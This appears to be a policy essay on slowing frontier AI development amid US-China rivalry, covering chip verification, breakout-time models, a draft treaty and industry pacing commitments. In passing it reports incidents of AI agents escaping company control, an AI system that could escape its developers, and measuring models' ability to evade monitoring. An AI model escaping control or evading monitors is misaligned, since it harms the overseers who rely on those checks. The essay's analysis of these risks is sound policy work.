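Governments can also disagree about who would be at risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If this is right, countries could reduce the danger by agreeing on safety standards as well as on speed. But a government that trusts its own developers might decide that only its rival needs to slow down.

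AI can also give dangerous abilities to people whom neither government controls. Gibbons quotes two experts who say nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful general-purpose tool to the public. She notes that the head of an AI company can decide to release such a tool almost alone, much as an American president can alone order a nuclear launch. Users might then use the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Amodei told CBS that bioterrorism is in no government's interest, according to Fox News. The shared interest in preventing it resembles the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty and makes a narrow agreement on misuse easier. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce than the treaty because a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

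### Whether there is a race

According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. They see a possible arms race in military uses of AI. Some prefer to call the wider competition a "technology race", and one compares it to the space race, in which the superpowers competed partly for prestige. The choice of words affects policy because a rival's advances hurt a country in an arms race but may help it in a technology race.

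Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes a more radical criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the race is partly a product of American rhetoric. The Cairo Review likewise associates the winner-takes-all view particularly with American policymakers and think tanks. Some Americans also gain from this view. Abiri describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned in 2025 that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, though the warning could be true even if it helped their case.

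The usual reply is that China's plans and spending show real competition. In 2017 its government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 it created a third state investment fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power.

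There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government is rushing to build superintelligence before the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission accuses China of using subsidies to seek global dominance in AI, but it lists AI alongside batteries, robotics, aviation and chips. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. A government with those priorities would lose less from a cap on frontier training than many Americans assume, provided it could still buy or make enough chips to run its models.

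American rhetoric may also be making the race more real. Zhang writes that Chinese technologists used to believe they shared ideals and business interests with their American counterparts, and are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Her evidence comes from engineers and internet commenters, not from the officials who would negotiate an agreement. Still, Liu's post shows how talk of keeping AI out of Chinese hands can give a talented engineer another reason to stay at DeepSeek.

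### What the nuclear past can still teach

The race to build the atomic bomb is a poor basis for predicting that no country will hold back from AI, because Germany dropped out of that race. The circumstances also differ. The Americans were building a weapon during a world war, while today's AI developers are mostly selling products in peacetime and could lose control of what they build.

The comparison holds much better for how governments misjudge each other, because those mistakes don't depend on the technology. American officials overestimated the German bomb programme and then underestimated the Soviet one. Published test results make them less likely to misjudge China's current AI models, but reveal little about secret projects or Beijing's intentions.

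The lesson that leads don't last applies even more strongly to AI. The Soviet Union had stolen designs but still had to build reactors and factories. A country that stole a trained model could run it as soon as it had enough chips.

The Cold War treaties remain good evidence that enemies can accept limits, because each side's interest in avoiding something worse made those limits possible. But they are a poor guide to what an AI agreement should contain, because negotiators could count missile silos, while counting copies of a model would be pointless. An AI agreement would have to limit chips or training instead.

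Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, also draw from the failure of the Baruch Plan the lesson that a rival won't consider an agreement fair if it locks in the other side's lead. This lesson applies to AI with little change. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what would keep them both safe. The superpowers became vulnerable to each other only after years of building bombs. AI could make both countries vulnerable sooner, because an American system that escaped its developers' control could do as much damage in China as in the United States, even if China had nothing comparable.

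## Whether either side could check that the other had slowed down

Premise 3 is that neither side could check whether the other was complying with a limit on chips or training. To do that, each side would need to know how many chips the other had, whether those chips were training a new model or running an old one, whether the other side's researchers were finding better algorithms, and whether it had hidden a data centre.

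Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the possible methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They assume that the cheater is a government with plenty of money and skill, but still think checking is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough. However, most of the methods they describe needed years of development.

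### Finding the chips

The largest AI data centres are easy to see from space. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but the top of their range was nearly four times the bottom. So satellite images can show that a big site exists, but they give only a rough idea of how many chips it holds and don't show what the chips are doing.

Smaller sites are harder to spot. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^25 operations would need a tenth as many chips and less than five megawatts, an amount many ordinary industrial buildings use.

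Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips rather than search for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, count the chips at declared data centres and install cameras to check that none were removed. Physical inspections like these could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Because China makes some of its own chips, American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

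The records would be missing many chips from the start. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they could support 14 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. But they are probably spread among many buyers, and even the Chinese government may not know where they all are. An agreement would need a way to find such chips or persuade their owners to declare them.

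Future chips could help with verification by reporting their location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives five milliseconds after the server sent the signal, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a cheater who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this.

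### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a more powerful model. One way to tell is to have each data centre keep a register of every job it runs. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of jobs and compare the results with the register. If 5 per cent of the entries were false and inspectors checked 100 entries at random, they would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. But they would need to rerun the jobs in a data centre that both countries trusted with the code, and the register wouldn't cover chips that their owner hadn't declared.

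Inspectors could also limit training without access to any code, by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a customer only has to send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the data centre but only minor changes to existing technology.

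They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connected to. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) profiles a small group of engineers working on verification technology. But the tools were still not ready in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's survey of the field by David (in Somerville) (2026).

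For now, he concludes, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to turn back on. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest option to check, though it is also the most drastic. A mild slowdown that leaves customers' services running needs technology that doesn't yet exist in usable form.

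A pause on all training would probably be easier to check than a limit on its size, because inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying entirely on this approach. A slowdown would let some training continue, so inspectors would have to check that it stayed within a limit.

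The two countries could develop verification tools together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says this Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control. Chinese and Western researchers co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for verification research that both sides trust and acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity.

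### Research and hidden sites

Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to detect, because a new algorithm can be described in a few pages. Inspectors could interview researchers, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect both to work well, and neither needs new technology. But whistleblowers can come forward late. The scientist who exposed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. AI may also make whistleblowers rarer, because a project in which AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people.

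AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine both the hardware and the company's data, which would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. That is persuasive for data centres where inspectors are present, but a cheater would look for a data centre that the inspectors didn't know about.

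Nuclear inspectors have missed a secret weapons programme before. Iraq ran one in the 1980s while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected its declared nuclear sites. The Gulf War exposed the programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI from nuclear verification. As Gan notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the study stresses quick detection and rules that governments update as the technology changes. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development could be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already solved. That preparation includes inventing ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He also recommended setting up an incomplete inspection system early, so governments could quickly fill its gaps once they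 had the political will.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it would miss | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy monitoring | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Chip accounting from the factory | Where each new chip goes | Chips sold or smuggled before the records began | Partly |
| Inspectors | How many chips a declared site has | Undeclared sites | Yes, if the host agrees |
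| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | A chip whose secret key someone has copied | Not securely enough |
| Devices that record what chips do | Whether a declared chip is training a model | Chips without the device | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Projects whose staff stay silent | Yes |

### A draft agreement from 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues combine many of these methods in a draft treaty. They also work at MIRI, and they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council, and each could carry out its own checks on the other.

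The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models.

By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold but nearly five years to reach the upper one, so a single unmonitored cluster poses little threat. But 20 such clusters, if they could work together without losing speed, would reach the upper threshold of 10^24 operations in three months. Those 320 chips would be worth about $10 million and would not show up in satellite images. Enforcing the upper threshold therefore depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

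To find existing chips, the coalition would use intelligence agencies, supply records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would also ban research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence and on anything that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say the research bans would be narrow, but somebody would have to decide which papers they covered, and the bans might later expand to more subjects.

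Enforcement begins with export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project directly. This might stop a small country, but it is harder to imagine the coalition doing it to China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons. With those two, the draft has to rely mainly on each side being able to resume development if the other cheats.

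Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement "does not yet exist". They also list its drawbacks. The world would give up useful new AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments might also abuse their new powers, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has little reason to accept a halt that could last for decades.

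The thresholds are also very low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a new model with that much computation would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose cautious thresholds because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms and data will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

### How long a government would have to respond

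A government that detects cheating also needs time to act. Breakout means leaving an agreement, or secretly breaking it, to gain a lead before others can respond. Gan, an economist, asks how long breakout would take and how that time would change during a pause.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. That gives the leader up to 12 months to discover the cheating and restart.

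But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their total compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, even though neither country's AI has changed. The follower needs 8.61 months to catch up after a year of pausing, and 5.74 months after two years.

A numerical case shows why this matters. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause before paying for monitoring, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If p is the chance that the other side catches a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

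p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If monitoring exposes cheats at an average rate of m a month and the other side has w months to respond, p is 1 − e^(−mw), and m must be at least 0.383/w.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a mutual pause and a race, so m can't be more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

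| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

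An agreement can therefore last only while enough monitoring to deter cheating costs less than each country gains by cooperating. Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, even a three-year pause fails the test before it ends unless monitoring becomes cheaper or cooperation more valuable. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, for example, the agreement could last until month 25.5.

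The dates depend heavily on invented numbers, and some seem too optimistic when applied to the United States and China. The model assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute and that the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which implies that the leader has nearly 60 times as much compute. The United States has perhaps seven to nine times as much as China, which would put Chinese research at 33 to 38 per cent of the American speed. Gan finds that an agreement could last eight months if the follower runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and two and a half months at 42 per cent. So with today's compute gap, the agreement might fail within the first year.

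Deterring cheating is also easier than stopping it. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway will succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one time in ten at the start of the pause would require monitoring about three and a half times as intense as either country is willing to pay for. The cost of monitoring also excludes the risk, raised by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections can expose a country to attack.

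Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, but in the main example the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it paused for the full three years while the follower cheated. The time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that limited the number of chips as well as their use would slow or stop this decline.

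### When better algorithms replace computing power

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that these included some of the models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent capability gains to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to a Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

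The hardest objection to limits based on compute is that very capable models may be trained with less. California and New York both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so their laws may miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But better algorithms would gradually make that limit outdated too, which is why MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as training.

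Better algorithms would also make cheating easier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Plan A relies on publishing algorithmic advances and assumes that inspectors will be watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. If small hidden clusters can also exploit them, publication helps cheaters. But Vladimir Nesov replies in the same discussion that a claim about "most" Claude models may not cover the strongest ones. He guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the most dangerous capabilities may still require a large training run.

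A limit on all the compute that a country devotes to AI research would be harder to get around than a limit on individual runs. Developers need chips to test new algorithms, generate data and run the AI agents that do their research, and Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also argues for restricting it, using a model in which

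progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same, halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 per cent, and halving the speed of progress would require cutting compute by nearly 80 per cent. A limit on compute could therefore work, but it would have to be severe. AI agents count as labour in this model, so inspectors would also have to monitor how many were doing research.

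Measuring research compute means checking how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job and let auditors examine the records. They admit that their basic method wouldn't hold up if a slowdown gave companies a strong incentive to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. A government trying to deceive another government would be harder to catch than a company.

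### Measuring what models can do

Another approach is to limit what models can do, regardless of how developers built them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Inspectors can use it as a warning before the model is finished.

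In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a limit might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

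He proposes tracking several measures together, including loss, finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests reporting how a company divides its compute and how well it oversees its AI agents. These measures would detect progress from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute can miss.

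Inspectors would have to test the models that companies keep private, which can score higher than the ones they release. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while its strongest released model scored 179.4. Inspectors would also have to prevent cheating on the tests. Kaplan argues that a company can worsen its loss figures with almost no downside, but can lower its capability scores only by selling a worse product or by lying, which auditors might discover. His argument is less reassuring for a secret government project, which has no customers.

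Another problem with testing is that evidence that reassures a rival can also help it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent testing organisation, access to its internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic would have even more reason to keep such evidence from Chinese inspectors.

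Some Nvidia chips already have a secure mode in which two countries could run a test both had approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. The INF Treaty's factory sensor solved a similar problem for missiles. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined government. Even a perfectly secure test could only measure the model a country chose to submit, so inspectors would still need to look for other chips that might be running a better one.

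## Slowing down among companies and allies while China continues

According to premise 5, if the United States slowed down without China, it would only give away its lead. Amodei used to say nearly the same. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Eight months later, however, he asked American companies to slow down.

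### How the companies came round to a slower pace

Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. OpenAI called for an international body on AI. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the argument that followed about when slowing down would be wise and whether it made sense to prepare. Incidents with escaped AI agents at several companies that summer made many people far more worried.

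A promise to slow down if others do has no effect until somebody goes first. In September, Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic took this step alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

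Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and to use that time to make it safe. He doesn't want companies to stop training models.

He also ranked the agreements that governments might reach in the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

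Other company leaders responded warmly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. OpenAI then paused training and cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns, without waiting for others to act, though Parrack counts these among the setbacks caused by moving too fast.

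In November, Amodei outlined a law that would make much of this mandatory. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

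### How long a lead lasts at a slower pace

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow down more than that, those projects could pull ahead.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much time this allows. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its pace to a fraction r of what it was, while the follower moves at the leader's old pace. After t months the follower has made t months of progress and the leader only rt, so the lead has shrunk by (1 − r)t. The two are level when this equals L, which happens after

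t = L/(1 − r)

| Leader's new pace | 3-month lead lasts | 7-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| Nine-tenths | 30 months | 70 months | 90 months |

A partial slowdown makes the lead last longer than a full stop would, but it doesn't increase the total delay. A leader that is seven months ahead would use up its lead in 14 months at half pace or in seven months at a full stop, and either way it could delay its progress by at most seven months. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two. On these assumptions, the United States couldn't delay that long by itself without falling behind.

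The most questionable assumption is that China would keep up the old American pace. If China moves at a fraction f of that pace, the lead lasts L/(f − r) months when f is greater than r, and otherwise never runs out.

China's pace depends partly on how much its developers copy from American models. If half of their progress depends on American progress and the Americans slow to half pace, the Chinese slow to three-quarters, and the seven-month American lead lasts 28 months. That allows 14 months of delay, which is within the range Amodei wants. But if only a tenth of Chinese progress depends on American progress, the lead lasts less than 16 months. *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, it argues, American companies acting together could slow the frontier almost as effectively as a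 global agreement, and much sooner, though it admits that this is speculation.

Even then, the effect on China might come late, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the stronger models already on the market until they caught up. *America First* also points out that companies could slow their releases without slowing their internal work as much. That would protect the lead but do less for safety, because developers can lose control of a model while they are still testing it.

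Theft would shorten the lead much more abruptly. If China stole the best American model, the lead would fall almost to zero, and an American company running at half pace would be behind within weeks. But a company that races can lose its lead to theft just as easily. Parrack thinks that nobody can rely on the American lead until the laboratories are secure against a foreign government, that securing them would probably take government help, and that pacing would give them time to do it. Security would be a good use of the first months of a slowdown, since everything later depends on it.

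Chip controls affect f directly. If tighter controls cut the Chinese pace to 80 per cent, a seven-month lead would last 23 months with the Americans at half pace. If the Americans also moved at 80 per cent, it would last indefinitely. If looser controls let China move 20 per cent faster, the lead would last only ten months with the Americans at half pace. But controls mostly limit how many new chips a country gets, so tightening them now would have little effect on the chips China already has.

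Parrack is more optimistic because of the American advantage in compute. He estimates that it lets a leading American laboratory do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, so the American laboratory could run at about 53 per cent of its full speed and still keep pace with a Chinese one that copied nothing. He adds that a steadier pace might delay progress less than it seems to, because failed training runs and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

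He also argues that the United States would be stronger even if the two countries' models were equally good. Suppose it has nine units of compute to China's one, China spends half of its unit on research, and the United States spends the same amount. The United States would then have 8.5 units left to run its models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. This is a good response to the fear that the United States would lose if China's models were as good as its own. The ratio is slightly too high, though, because several American companies would be doing overlapping research and each would need its own compute for it. Parrack himself considers the possibility that China would pool its compute while the United States couldn't.

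A country that slows down can also speed up again. If American companies ran at half pace for seven months, their seven-month lead would fall to three and a half months, and they could keep that lead by returning to full speed. To do this safely, they would need to know how far China had come, including in any secret project. The lead would also shrink quickly if AI began to speed up its own development in China. If a Chinese project doubled its pace while American companies ran at half pace, it would close a seven-month gap in less than five months.

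Premise 5 is therefore right that slowing down alone uses up the lead, but wrong that the United States would get nothing for it. It would gain time, and might gain quite a lot if China depends heavily on copying. The lead looks large enough for a short or mild slowdown, but a slowdown of several years would need China's agreement or much stronger controls on its chips.

### Who gains from a slowdown

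David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, is one of the best-known opponents of a slowdown. He and other opponents say that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defends Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

The case against a slowdown depends heavily on its size. Running at nine-tenths of full speed would take nearly six years to use up a seven-month lead, so China would gain little, but it would also delay dangerous capabilities by only about five weeks a year. Opponents have a better case against a slowdown large enough to make a real difference to safety, because it would use up the lead quickly.

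Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to favor itself and burden its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because if every frontier developer has to slow down, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage. A law could exempt small developers, but it would still restrict the large ones that hope to overtake Anthropic.

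But companies also profit from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in 2025 and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already cited the Chinese threat in an essay against AI regulation. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because his company would benefit should be just as suspicious of Wang and Andreessen, though none of these interests are evidence of how dangerous AI is.

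Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, is also suspicious of Amodei's plan, but because he wants more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, and he thinks Amodei is sincere. But he objects that all three steps benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay came out, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

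Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors pay them as much as its engineers earn, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will sooner or later apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an enormous fraud. In October, Anthropic decided to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This shows that Anthropic had the final say, but it doesn't prove Karpf right, since the company had a plausible reason.

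Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him about both state laws and lawsuits.

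Mowshowitz is less impressed by Amodei's "Race to the Top", the theory that a leading company can get others to copy its safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to copy its precautions, which he considers "woefully inadequate", and also to race to superintelligence.

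Karpf's objection also matters for the rivalry with China, because a slowdown that a company can end whenever it likes gives China no reason to slow down in return. But as long as the US government refuses to legislate, rejecting voluntary evaluators would leave the companies with even less oversight.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of them:

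1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

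The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing the vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

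Nothing in the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

By early December the companies had mostly agreed on dates. They met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they promised. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is the vaguest. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January, according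 to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Anthropic has gone further and begun working with embedded evaluators. If the other companies' auditors get similar access, they could one day help verify a slowdown, because they would see how each company trains its models. For now, each company will choose its own auditor, which worries Karpf.

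### Alliances of democracies

Nearly all the frontier AI companies outside China are American, so a slowdown among democracies would mostly involve American companies. The allies matter more for the supplies they can withhold from China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they use. If any important supplier sold freely to China, American controls would do much less to slow China down. Allied countries also have land and electricity for data centres.

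Anthropic argues that democracies mainly have to "avoid squandering" their lead in compute. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips. One of them, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

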